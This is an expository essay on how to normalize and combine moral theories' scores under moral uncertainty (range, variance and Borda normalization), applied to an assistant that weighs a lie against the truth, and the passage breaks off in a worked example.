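The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this rule for moral uncertainty in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), calling it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. A decision-maker who follows it gives every theory's best option in a situation the same degree of rightness, and does the same for every theory's worst option. Lockhart makes an exception for a theory that ranks all the options equally, where the formula would divide by zero. He counts all of that theory's options as maximally right, so the theory has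 no effect on the choice.

Lockhart defends the principle by analogy with democratic elections. They count every qualified voter's ballot equally, however strongly each voter feels, and his principle likewise treats all theories equally. MacAskill and colleagues compare it to range voting, in which voters score each candidate from, say, 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. This allows a compromise to win. In their example, one theory gives options A, B and C the scores 10, 9 and 0, and another gives them 0, 90 and 100. With equal credences, the raw scores favour C over B by 50 to 49.5. When the second theory's scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 10 as well, B wins by 9 to 5, because it is nearly the best on both theories.

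Sepielli doubts that fairness is relevant here, since one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues agree that fairness cannot show how much is really at stake on each theory. But they argue that if there is no fact about how the theories compare, a decision-maker still needs a method that does not favour one of them, and that giving equally credible theories equal influence is a sensible aim. The case for equal influence is stronger in a system that treats credence as a share of public support, because each theory then stands for a group of people, who can be treated unfairly.

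The rule also limits the influence of theories with little support. A theory with a credence of 0.001 can change the difference between two options' weighted sums by at most 0.001, however large a finite penalty it gives one of them. And a developer can explain the rule to users in one sentence.

### The same rule for people

Economists have studied the same formula as a way to combine people's preferences. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) start from Kenneth Arrow's conditions for turning individual preferences into a social ranking, which no method can satisfy together unless it makes one person a dictator. They weaken these conditions and prove that the only rule that meets the weaker set is to scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them up. The main change is to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires society's ranking of two options to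 depend only on how individuals rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens let society's ranking also depend on how strong individuals' preferences are. An irrelevant option can therefore affect the result, though according to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on normalization methods, every normalization that respects unanimous preferences has this defect unless it makes one party a dictator.

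A newer derivation, in Karni and Weymark's *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (2024), makes it clearer what the 0-to-1 scale assumes. They interpret a person's score for an option as the probability of the best option in a lottery between the best and worst options that the person would find exactly as good as the option itself. A utilitarian score of 0.1 for the truthful offer then means that the offer is as good as a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of (a) and a 90 per cent chance of (d).

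Karni and Weymark build on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that individuals and society all follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, and that society prefers one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects. Society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, so Karni and Weymark add an axiom of impartiality, which says that society should be indifferent between two lotteries if exactly two people disagree about them and their preferences are equally strong. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a utility difference of *d* for each person, indifference requires w₁*d* − w₂*d* = 0, so the weights must be equal.

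The proof works only if equal gaps on the 0-to-1 scale represent equally strong preferences. Karni and Weymark present this as a normative judgement, which treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not. The corresponding judgement about moral theories is that the distance from best to worst matters equally on each. This is Lockhart's principle, so the theorem gives no independent reason to accept it. The theorem does show that the principle and Harsanyi's conditions together determine the weights.

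Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from how a social planner trades one person's chance of a favourite outcome against another's. They require this rate of exchange to depend only on those two people's preferences, which rules out extra weight for someone whose preferences are unusual. A second axiom prevents the planner from discounting preferences that seem in bad taste, and a third requires equal treatment. Their proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people. With three theories in place of people, that means at least 19 options, so the proof does not cover the short lists that an AI assistant usually compares.

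All these derivations also give everyone the same weight, while credences often differ. If 60 of 100 people hold utilitarian preferences and 40 hold deontological ones, adding up their scaled utilities gives the same ranking as MEC with credences of 0.6 and 0.4. But both newer proofs assume that each person has a preference between some pair of lotteries to which everyone else is indifferent. Two people with identical preferences violate this assumption. Dhillon and Mertens's theorem better suits a population divided into camps, since one of its axioms prevents a person's weight from depending on how many others share the same preferences.

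### Why the best and the worst option?

*Fair Utilitarianism* notes that economists have proposed the 0-to-1 scale many times and criticized it almost as often. A common complaint is that the scale is arbitrary. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that giving 0 to the worst option and 1 to the *sum* of all the scores would treat people just as symmetrically. Sepielli asks why Lockhart equalizes the distance from the worst to the best rather than, say, the distance from the mean to the best.

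These alternatives can change the verdict. In the four-option example, Sen's version divides the utilitarian scores by 115 and the deontological scores by 2, and the lie wins by 0.43 to 0.29. Under Sepielli's version, the truth wins. Both versions treat the two theories symmetrically, so symmetry alone cannot justify range normalization. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord try to settle the matter by defining "equal say" precisely in two ways. Given reasonable assumptions, variance normalization follows from both definitions, but range normalization follows from only one.

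The highest and lowest scores set the whole scale, so one bad score can distort all the others. Suppose the utilitarian network wrongly gives the pointless lie −900 instead of 0. The normalized gap between (a) and (b) then shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09, and the threshold credence falls from 0.474 to 0.083, even though the network's raw scores for (a) and (b) are unchanged and the pointless lie was never a serious candidate. Trained networks do make such errors on unusual inputs, so a developer who uses the range should check the extreme scores first.

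An advantage of using only the highest and lowest scores is that duplicate options make no difference. If a developer lists two wordings of the same lie as separate options, the highest and lowest scores don't change. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* tests five normalizations against four formal properties, including insensitivity to duplicates, and only range normalization has all four.

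### Trivial choices and grave ones

In his 2006 review of Lockhart's book, Sepielli raised the more serious objection that the principle treats theories equally even when much more is at stake on one than on another. *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (Sepielli 2013) develops the criticism at length. Suppose the assistant is helping someone decline an invitation. A white lie would spare the host a moment's disappointment, worth 0.2 on the utilitarian model's original scale, but the deontological model forbids it. Range normalization turns that 0.2 into a gap of 1, and the gap would still be 1 if the lie would save the host's life.

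With only two options, range normalization ignores stakes. Every theory that is not indifferent gives 1 to the option it prefers and 0 to the other, so an option's weighted sum is the total credence of the theories that prefer it. MEC then reduces to choosing the option most likely to be right. A developer who normalized the scores of An and Du's models within each two-action dilemma would get a credence-weighted vote, regardless of how far apart each model's scores were.

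MacAskill and colleagues reply that if two theories are incomparable, there is no fact about whether a situation has higher stakes on one than on the other, so equal ranges misrepresent nothing. This reply covers comparisons between theories but not comparisons within one. A utilitarian can say, without consulting any other view, that saving a life matters far more than avoiding a moment's disappointment, and range normalization within each decision discards this information. A developer can keep it by computing the range over many situations, which leaves a tiny gap between the options' scores for the white lie and a large one for the rescue.

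That remedy is hard to apply to theories that set no upper or lower limit on value. On Totalism, adding another happy person always makes the world better, so no possible world is the best. Sepielli objects that Lockhart's principle gives no guidance when a theory has no best or worst option. The set of all possible options may have no maximum or minimum, although a finite list always has both. The developer could impose limits, but they would determine the theory's influence. Doubling the distance between them would halve every gap between normalized utilitarian scores, and Totalism provides no reason to prefer one pair of limits to another.

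### A classifier with nearly all its scores at the two ends

A deontological classifier trained on clear cases may give almost every option a score near 0 or near 1. Suppose that it gives exactly 0 to forbidden options and 1 to permitted ones, and that a utilitarian model spreads its scores over the whole scale. Whenever the utilitarian model prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one, the deontological gap is 1. The utilitarian gap is 1 only if the forbidden option is the best available and the permitted one is the worst. If *p* is the credence in deontology, the forbidden option has the higher weighted sum only if

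utilitarian gap > *p* / (1 − *p*)

At a credence of 0.5 in deontology, the right-hand side is 1, which no gap can exceed. Equal credences therefore give the deontological model a veto. If any option is permitted, no forbidden option can beat all the permitted ones, and the utilitarian scores only determine which permitted option wins. At a credence of 0.4, the utilitarian gap must exceed 0.67. If the utilitarian model spaces ten options evenly from 0 to 1, only 6 of the 45 pairs are that far apart, so deontology would win most conflicts despite its lower credence.

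MacAskill and colleagues use an extreme case to argue that range normalization does not give theories equal say. Sophie has a credence of 1 per cent in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If the range covers all possible options, lying falls as far below the best option on the absolutist theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony does on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001 per cent. If the range covered only the two options at the door, the gap between them would be 1 on each theory, and she would lie.

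The veto arises because the scores take only two values, so a classifier that sorted acts into polite and impolite would have it too. An absolutist may still welcome the veto, since a prohibition is supposed to override benefits.

When every option is permissible, a real classifier causes a different problem, because range normalization magnifies small differences between its scores. Suppose the assistant can choose only between the truthful offer and silence, with the same probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99 as in the discussion of lexical priority. Range normalization stretches the difference from 0.01 to 1, so the assistant stays silent whenever the credence in deontology is above 0.5. Lockhart's exception for indifferent theories does not apply, because the scores are not exactly equal. A threshold would again restore the tie. The developer can also keep the difference at 0.01 by using the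 classifier's fixed limits of 0 and 1 in the formula instead of the lowest and highest scores in the list.

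## Variance normalization

Variance normalization divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how far the scores typically lie from their mean. Every option in the reference set affects the standard deviation, whereas only the best and the worst affect the range. For *n* options, with μ as the mean of a theory's scores, the standard deviation σ and the rescaled score V are

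σ = √( Σ (CW(*a*) − μ)² / *n* ) and V(*a*) = (CW(*a*) − μ) / σ

Statisticians call V a z-score. Despite the rule's name, a developer should divide by the standard deviation σ, not the variance σ². Doubling a theory's scores doubles σ but quadruples σ², so dividing by σ² would leave the result dependent on the theory's arbitrary unit.

Subtracting the mean makes no difference to the choice. Under MEC, the weighted sum for an option *a* is

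Σᵢ Cᵢ × CWᵢ(*a*) / σᵢ − Σᵢ Cᵢ × μᵢ / σᵢ

If the credences are the same for every option, the part after the minus sign does not depend on *a*, so it subtracts the same amount from every option's sum and does not affect the choice. If a system gave deontology a higher credence when scoring lies than when scoring other options, that part would vary between options and could change which one wins. Dividing by σ does affect the choice, because it determines how much a score difference under one theory counts relative to a score difference under another.

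In the four-option example, the utilitarian scores have a mean of 28.75 and a standard deviation of 41.29. The deontological scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A lie that averts a large loss | 1.73 | −1 | 0.36 |
| (b) The truth plus an offer of help | −0.45 | 1 | 0.27 |
| (c) Silence | −0.58 | 1 | 0.21 |
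| (d) A pointless lie | −0.70 | −1 | −0.85 |

The assistant now lies, whereas it told the truth with range normalization. The gap between (a) and (b) is now 2.18 on the utilitarian scores (90 / 41.29) and 2.00 on the deontological ones (1 / 0.5). The threshold credence in deontology rises from 0.474 to 0.522.

The result reverses because the two sets of scores are distributed differently. Half the deontological scores are at the top of their range and half are at the bottom, so their standard deviation is half the range, the largest it can be. Three of the four utilitarian scores are between 0 and 10 and the fourth is 100, so their standard deviation is only 41 per cent of the range. Dividing each set by its standard deviation therefore leaves the utilitarian scores with a wider range than the deontological ones, and a larger gap between the high score and the rest. If the utilitarian scores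 are left unchanged, the assistant tells the truth when the deontological scores are multiplied by more than 90. Range normalization is equivalent to multiplying them by 100, and variance normalization to multiplying them by 82.6.

The two rules can't differ by much when there are few options. The range of *n* scores is always between 2 and √(2*n*) standard deviations. With four options the upper limit is 2.83, so switching from one rule to the other can change one theory's influence relative to another's by a factor of at most 1.41. In the example the factor is 1.21, which is enough to reverse a close result. With 100 options, the factor can reach 7.

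### The principle of equal say

Analysts in other fields often choose a standardization to suit their purpose. In *How to standardize (if you must)*, D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci (2017) discuss problems such as comparing research output across disciplines, and treat the choice of statistics as subjective. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord look for a reason to prefer one normalization over another. They judge normalizations by a principle of equal say, which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what the decision-maker does, in a sense that must be made precise.

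Proponents of variance normalization want to be neutral about which theory is correct. Someone very confident in any theory should not generally end up doing things that are terrible according to that theory. A choice of unit that seems harmless can cause this. For example, if the unit is set so that Totalism and Averagism agree about worlds that contain one person, Totalism prevails in nearly every decision about population, even if Averagism has much higher credence. If they agree about worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, Averagism prevails.

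The principle counts against the alternatives that Sen and Sepielli mentioned. Sepielli's version divides by the distance from the mean to the best option, which is 71.25 for the utilitarian scores in the example. Reversing those scores, so that the four options get 0, 90, 95 and 100, reduces the distance to 28.75 and gives the theory about two and a half times as much influence, although the gaps are the same size. Sen's version has the opposite bias. The range and the standard deviation are the same for a theory and its reversal.

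Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue against range normalization with the case of Sophie and the murderer at the door, in which a theory that sorts options into two classes overrides a theory with a few extreme scores. They admit that such cases cannot single out variance as the measure to normalize, because the mean absolute deviation (the average distance of the scores from their median) and the mean absolute difference (the average gap between the scores of two options) also reduce the two-class theory's advantage, and intuition does not decide among the three. They therefore offer two formal arguments for variance, which MacAskill and colleagues trace to a 2013 manuscript by Cotton-Barratt, *Geometric Reasons for Normalising Variance to Aggregate Preferences*.

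### Theories as vectors of equal length

The geometric argument runs as follows.

1. A theory's scores for *n* options are the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space.
2. A theory that gives every option the same score never affects the choice. The points for such theories form a straight line.
3. A theory's influence is the distance from its point to the nearest point on that line.
4. The nearest point has the theory's mean as every coordinate, so by Pythagoras the distance is √Σ(CW(*a*) − μ)², which equals √*n* × σ.
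5. Every theory scores the same *n* options, so equal influence requires equal standard deviations.

One can picture each theory as an arrow that starts at the line of indifference. The arrow's direction represents what the theory favours and how strongly, relative to its other judgements. Normalization makes all the arrows the same length without changing their directions.

Step 3 carries most of the weight, because there is more than one way to measure distance. The straight-line distance adds up squared deviations and takes the root. One could also add up the absolute deviations, which leads to the mean absolute deviation, or take only the largest deviation, which leads back to the range. In the four-option example the three distances are:

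| How to measure distance | Utilitarian | Deontological | Deontological multiplier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute deviations | 105 | 2 | 52.5 | Lie |
| Straight line | 82.6 | 1 | 82.6 | Lie |
| Largest deviation | 50 | 0.5 | 100 | Truth |

In their book, MacAskill and colleagues present only the straight-line version and conclude that variance normalization is the only way to give theories equal say. In their more cautious article, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that straight-line distance is not obviously right for a space of moral scores, but favour it because it alone treats all directions alike. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015), a work on voting theory, offers some independent support by proving that only one Riemannian metric, the "round" metric of a sphere, respects the natural symmetries of the space of utilities. But the other two distances in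 the table are not Riemannian, so the theorem doesn't exclude them.

It is also unclear why treating all directions alike should matter morally. Rotating the space mixes the scores of different options, so a score for lying becomes partly a score for silence, and no moral idea corresponds to this. Relabelling the options and reversing a theory's scores do have clear meanings, but all three distances stay the same under both.

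The geometric argument treats each theory separately and counts every option equally. This makes it easy to apply, but whether a theory changes a choice depends on what the other theories favour, and the length of a theory's arrow does not measure that.

### The value of a little more credence

The other argument does consider the rival theories. It adapts voting power, the probability that one person's vote decides an election when every way the others might vote is equally likely. Since theories have credences instead of single votes, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask what would happen if the decision-maker's credence in a theory rose by a tiny amount *p*.

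Suppose the theory favours option A over option B by a gap *g* on its normalized scale. The extra credence switches the choice from B to A only if B was ahead by less than about *p* × *g*. For someone who knows nothing about the other theories' verdicts, the probability of a lead that small is proportional to *p* × *g*, and so to *g*. Averaged over all pairs of options, this probability is proportional to the mean absolute difference. If equal say means an equal chance of being decisive, the mean absolute difference is the statistic to equalize.

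For a utilitarian, settling whether a million people die matters far more than settling whether someone gets a pinprick. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore multiply the probability of switching a choice by the gain from switching it. The gain is the gap *g* between the two options, and the probability is proportional to *g*, so the expected gain is proportional to *g*². For two options drawn at random, the average of *g*² is 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the theory's scores, so theories get equal expected gains if and only if their variances are equal.

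This version of the argument depends on a specific kind of ignorance. The combined score of all the other views must vary smoothly and be no more likely to favour one option than another, and no pattern of scores can be ruled out. The chance that an option is available must also not depend on which other options are available.

A system with three trained models doesn't meet these conditions. Its developer can look up how the other two models score the options, and the three theories agreed on most of An and Du's dilemmas. Equal variance gives such models equal say only from the standpoint of someone who hasn't seen any of their verdicts.

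MacAskill and colleagues find this argument more compelling than the geometric one. It has the advantage that the squares follow from multiplying a probability by a gain, whereas in the geometric argument they come from the choice of distance. But saying that two theories gain equally requires a common unit, which the theories were supposed to lack. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord measure the gain on the same normalized scale that they use to make the choice, and prove that only variance normalization then gives every theory the same expected gain. This makes the rule self-consistent, but it doesn't show that one standard deviation of utilitarian value is worth one standard deviation of deontological value.

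A developer who interprets credence as public support could reasonably consider only a theory's chance of being decisive, just as elections count a lukewarm vote the same as a passionate one. She would then use the mean absolute difference, which sets the deontological multiplier in the example at 76.3, and the assistant would still lie.

### Rare catastrophes and rare prohibitions

The standard deviation squares deviations, so a few extreme scores can dominate it. Suppose a theory's ordinary options have a standard deviation of 1, and one option in a million scores a million lower than the rest. The standard deviation rises to about 1,000, and the theory's influence over ordinary choices falls to about a thousandth of what it was. The mean absolute deviation would only roughly double.

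One reply draws on the voting-power argument. Whenever the catastrophe is an available option, it lies about 1,000 standard deviations below the alternatives, so the theory overrides almost any rival. The theory therefore has less influence over everyday choices but more over those where most is at stake by its own standards. However, in a system that never faces a choice involving the catastrophe, the theory would only lose influence.

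Rare prohibitions work the same way. If a deontological model gives 0 to a share *q* of the options and 1 to the rest, the normalized gap between a permitted and a forbidden option is

1 / √(*q* × (1 − *q*))

The gap is 2 if the model forbids half the options, about 10 if it forbids one in a hundred, and 100 if it forbids one in ten thousand. The less often the model forbids something, the harder each prohibition is to outweigh. With range normalization, the gap is 1 in every case.

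These figures also make Sophie's case less favourable to variance normalization than its defenders suggest. Suppose her lie would save four members of her family, and the absolutist theory, in which her credence is 1 per cent, forbids half of all options. She may lie only if 0.99 × 4 / σ exceeds 0.01 × 2, so the utilitarian standard deviation must be below 198 lives. If the utilitarian scale runs from 10 billion lives below the middle to 10 billion above it, options at the two ends can make up no more than about four in every ten thousand trillion. If they make up a larger share, variance normalization also tells her to give up her family. A lower credence in utilitarianism would reduce the share needed for this result, and range normalization would reduce it further.

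A trained network's mistakes can have the same effect as a real catastrophe. When the utilitarian network in the four-option example wrongly scores the pointless lie at −900, the threshold credence under variance normalization falls from 0.522 to 0.099. Under range normalization it falls to 0.083, which is only slightly worse.

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that the standard deviation has a practical advantage when the list of options is long. A developer can estimate it from a random sample, whereas the sample may well miss the best and worst options.

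### Infinite option sets and irrelevant distinctions

Unlike range normalization, variance normalization can handle many theories that have no best or worst option, which MacAskill and colleagues consider an advantage. They give each option a share of a total of 1 and weight its squared deviation by that share. Two wordings of the same lie can then split one share, so listing both doesn't affect the result. For example, an endless list of options with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on, has no best option, but the standard deviation of its scores is 1.41.

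The method fails if the scores grow too fast. With the same shares and scores of 1.5, 1.5², 1.5³ and so on, the mean is 3 but the standard deviation is infinite, and dividing by it would leave the theory with no influence. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* mentions a theory whose scores grow even faster, "exponential utilitarianism", which multiplies average utility by 2 to the power of the population. If the shares belong to populations of 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with an average utility of 1, even the mean is infinite.

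Someone also has to set the shares. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take them from the probabilities that a decision-maker would assign before learning anything about the world. A language model has no obvious equivalent of these probabilities, so the developer would have to choose the shares, thereby setting each theory's influence.

A further objection in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* concerns distinctions that no theory treats as important, such as the colour of the ink on a document. The objection arises when the options are plans that specify an action for every situation. Suppose situations X and Y are equally likely and each offers two actions. One theory scores the actions in X as 0 and 1 and is indifferent between those in Y. Another theory is indifferent between the actions in X and scores those in Y as 0 and 1. Across the four possible plans, each theory's expected scores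 have a standard deviation of 0.25.

If we divide Y into two equally likely versions that differ only in the colour of the ink, half the plans prescribe different actions in the two versions, so more of the second theory's expected scores fall in the middle. The standard deviation of those scores drops to 0.18, which raises the theory's influence relative to the other theory by 41 per cent. The ranges do not change. A defender could give a share only to plans that ignore the ink, but the developer would then have to list every irrelevant distinction in advance. An assistant that scores a handful of replies to one message can avoid the problem.

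### Indifference, and theories that do share a unit

If a theory gives all options the same score, the standard deviation of its scores is zero, so computing z-scores means dividing by zero. D'Agostino, Dardanoni and Ghiselli Ricci note that range normalization has the same problem. MacAskill and colleagues leave such a theory's scores unchanged, so the theory has no effect on the choice.

Near-indifference is harder to deal with. If a classifier gives two replies probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the normalized gap is 2. With only two options, every theory that is not exactly indifferent has a normalized gap of 2, so variance normalization produces the same credence-weighted vote as range normalization.

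MacAskill and colleagues themselves describe a version of this problem for whole theories. Their character Meursault gradually loses his moral beliefs, ceasing to value first art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. Less seems to be at stake on each view he adopts. But if equal variance were the correct way to compare theories, the total at stake would stay constant until he stopped valuing his own happiness, and then fall to zero. When he gave up art, he would have to conclude that everything else mattered more than he had thought.

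They make the same point with the two forms of utilitarianism that disagree only about animals. Their example has three options: an empty world, a world of 100 humans, and a world of 100 humans and 800 animals. The humans-only view scores them 0, 100 and 100, and the view that includes all sentient creatures scores them 0, 100 and 500. Equalizing the variances would make 100 human lives worth 4.6 times as much on the humans-only view as on the other, although the two views agree about the value of humans.

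For these reasons, MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalization only for theories that cannot be compared. There is no fact about the relative stakes of such theories, so setting their variances equal, like setting their ranges equal, cannot misstate it. In their article, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord allow that someone might use the rule even for comparable theories, to prevent one with tiny credence and enormous stakes from deciding everything. They say they disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how the theories really compare.

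When only some of the theories share a unit, MacAskill and colleagues keep that unit and normalize those theories as a group. For example, a developer might have a utilitarian model that counts only humans, another that counts all sentient creatures, and a deontological model. She would first put the two utilitarian models' scores on their common scale, then divide them by the standard deviation of the two sets combined. She would divide the deontological scores by their own standard deviation.

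## Ordinal normalization

Range and variance normalization rely on the relative sizes of the gaps between a model's scores. Those gaps mean nothing if the theory only ranks options, and they mislead if the model gets the order right but the sizes wrong. Ordinal normalization discards these gaps, keeps each theory's order, and gives every option a new number based on its position in that order.

### Why deontology may only rank options

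MacAskill and colleagues consider Kant's ethics a plausible example of a theory that only ranks options. For Kant, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need. They don't think it makes sense to ask, even roughly, whether the gap between murder and lying is larger on his view than the gap between lying and failing to help.

Their reason is that the sizes of the gaps between a theory's options have to be measured with gambles. A utilitarian who thinks that saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50 per cent chance of saving two, for example, must also think that saving two is twice as large an improvement on saving nobody as saving one is. This method works only if the theory's judgements about risk satisfy certain axioms. One axiom, continuity, requires that for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as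 good as the middle one. If the options are telling the truth, lying and murder, some gamble between telling the truth and committing murder must be exactly as bad as lying for certain. A theory that accepts no risk of murder, however small, to avoid a lie violates continuity. MacAskill and colleagues hold that Kant's ethics does this, and that other theories built to fit common-sense intuitions may violate the axioms too.

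This does not cover every deontologist. One might say that murder is far worse than lying, and that lying is only slightly worse than being unhelpful. A ranking alone would leave out these rough differences in severity, which are part of that view.

Ordinal and interval scales are equivalent for a theory that only sorts options into permitted and forbidden. Two values have a single gap between them, so any change that preserves their order is a change of unit and zero point. The distinction matters once a theory has three or more levels.

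### The Borda score

MEC needs numbers, and the best-known way to get them from a ranking is the Borda score, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. For an option *a*,

B(*a*) = (number of options ranked below *a*) − (number of options ranked above *a*)

Options tied with *a* count for neither side. In the four-option example, the utilitarian model ranks (b) below one option and above two, so (b) scores 1. The deontological model ranks (b) above the two lies and level with silence, so (b) scores 2.

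| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A lie that averts a large loss | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| (b) The truth plus an offer of help | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (c) Silence | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (d) A pointless lie | −3 | −2 | −2.5 |

The assistant chooses to tell the truth and offer help, and this option wins by a wider margin than under range normalization. The threshold credence in deontology is 0.333, compared with 0.474 under range normalization and 0.522 under standard deviation normalization.

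Because the deontological scores have only two levels, this change comes entirely from the utilitarian side. The 90 points that separate (a) from (b) now count as one place in a ranking. When the utilitarian ranking has no ties, each place is worth 2, and the deontological gap between a permitted and a forbidden option always equals *n*, the number of options. With a credence of *p* in deontology, a forbidden option therefore beats a permitted one only if

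utilitarian places between them > (*n* / 2) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

With four options and equal credences, the lie would have to rank more than two places above the truthful offer, but it ranks only one place above.

A simpler version of the score counts only the options below. *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* uses it for a person with a credence of 0.8 in Kantianism, which ranks A above B above C, and 0.2 in contractualism, which reverses the order. The weighted sums are 1.6, 1 and 0.4, so A wins. Without ties, the two versions always agree. With ties, the simpler one can shrink a theory's influence. If the deontological model forbade only (a), each permitted option would have one option below it, and the prohibition would count for no more than one place in the utilitarian ranking. Under the full definition it counts for two. MacAskill and colleagues prefer the full definition because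 it gives every theory's scores the same total, whether or not the theory has ties. (The total is always zero, though, even for a theory that ranks all the options equally and so has no influence at all.)

### Are equal steps justified?

The Borda score makes every step in a strict ranking the same size. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that this turns an ordinal theory into one with measurable gaps. If Kant's ethics doesn't determine whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and unhelpfulness, then equal steps add information that the theory doesn't contain, as any other spacing would.

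MacAskill and colleagues use the scores as a voting rule, without claiming that they measure choiceworthiness, and defend the rule partly by the verdicts it gives. In one of their cases, a judge is almost sure that a defendant is innocent but expects a deadly riot if she acquits him. She can convict (A), order a retrial (B) or acquit (C).

| Credence | Theory | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Utilitarianism | A, B, C |
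| 0.34 | Common-sense morality | B, C, A |
| 0.31 | Deontology | C, B, A |

Following the theory with the highest credence means convicting an innocent man, and so does choosing the option most likely to be right. A retrial is almost as likely to be right as conviction and is certain to be at least second best. Its weighted Borda score is 0.68, compared with −0.08 for acquittal and −0.6 for conviction.

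Their more general argument comes from a 1974 theorem by the economist H. Peyton Young about scoring rules, which give an option points for its place in each ranking and add the points up. Young's cancellation condition requires all the options to tie if, for every pair of options, the credence that the first is better equals the credence that the second is better. The Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies this condition.

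Cancellation is open to dispute. If one theory ranks A, B, C and an equally credible one ranks C, B, A, cancellation requires a three-way tie, but a cautious person might prefer B because neither theory ranks it last. MacAskill and colleagues answer that this preference is a form of risk aversion, and that anyone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness when scores are available should also be risk-neutral when only rankings are available. This position is consistent, but it means that the equal steps between ranks come from a general attitude to risk, not from Kant's moral theory.

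Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) say in *Computer Says I Don't Know* that treating moral uncertainty as a vote among theories overcomes the usual objections about incomparability. But voting only avoids comparing the theories, and a developer who uses Borda scores still decides how much one place in the utilitarian ranking counts relative to a prohibition in another theory.

### What a ranking protects against, and what it discards

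Borda scores depend only on the order of a model's scores, so distortions that preserve that order, such as halving a classifier's temperature, don't change them. The utilitarian network that scored saving a million lives barely above saving 1,000 still ranked the two correctly, so the small gap doesn't affect its Borda scores.

The protection also extends to extreme errors. The mistaken utilitarian score of −900 for the pointless lie sharply lowered the threshold credence under the other two normalizations. With Borda scores, the threshold stays at 0.333 because the pointless lie was already ranked last.

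Errors in a model's ranking still affect the Borda count. They are most likely between options with nearly equal scores, where they should matter least, yet each swap of neighbours changes both options' Borda scores by 2. A model that reliably ranks a rescue above a catastrophe but orders trivial options almost at random will add considerable noise to the count.

The drawback of this protection is that the size of a benefit no longer matters. If the lie averted a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, or brought a benefit of 11 against the truthful offer's 10, its Borda score would still be 3. Borda scores can also fail to favor a compromise. When one theory scores A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0 and another scores them at 0, 90 and 100, range normalization picks B, but Borda scores make the three options tie. MacAskill and colleagues therefore reject the Borda rule for theories in which the gaps between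 scores are meaningful.

A developer may still have a reason to use ordinal normalization, because a model's scores can misstate how much better one option is than another. For example, ranking the outputs of a utilitarian network trained on ranked pairs discards the sizes of these differences, which are part of the theory but which the network may never have learned.

### Ranks for some theories and scores for others

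Few systems contain only ordinal theories. Takeshita and colleagues set out a mixed procedure that Kyle Bogosian proposed in 2017 for intelligent machines, building on MacAskill's work:

1. Average the scores of any theories that share a unit, weighted by credence, and treat the result as one theory with their combined credence.
2. Give each ordinal theory Borda scores.
3. Divide every theory's scores, Borda or not, by their standard deviation.
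4. Multiply by credence and add.

In the four-option example, the procedure rescales the utilitarian scores just as variance normalization does. The deontological Borda scores of −2, 2, 2 and −2 have a standard deviation of 2, so they become −1, 1, 1 and −1. The weighted sums are therefore the same as under variance normalization, 0.36 for (a) and 0.27 for (b), so the assistant lies again.

For a theory with two levels, Borda scores only rescale the original scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale, so the mixed procedure departs from variance normalization only when an ordinal theory has three or more levels. Suppose the deontological model gives permissibility probabilities of 0.02 to the helpful lie, 0.01 to the pointless one, and 1 to the other two options. Variance normalization applied to the probabilities leaves the threshold credence at about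 0.52. The mixed procedure raises it to 0.61, because the difference of 0.01 between the two lies counts as a full step in the ranking, which raises the helpful lie's normalized score.

The other theories' scores can also still be distorted under this procedure. The mistaken score of −900 for the pointless lie lowers the threshold credence as much as it did under variance normalization.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the balance even between two ordinal theories, as MacAskill and colleagues note. Suppose one theory ranks A and B equally, above C and D, which it also ranks equally, and another ranks them D, C, B, A from best to worst. With equal credences and plain Borda scores, B and D tie for first place. After the division, B wins because the theory with ties has the smaller standard deviation and so gains weight.

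Step 1 causes a more serious problem. Suppose that a developer has these three models, and that the two utilitarian ones share a unit:

| Credence | Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | Deontological, ranks only | best | middle | worst |
| 2/9 | Utilitarian, first version | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3/9 | Utilitarian, second version | 0 | 10 | 20 |

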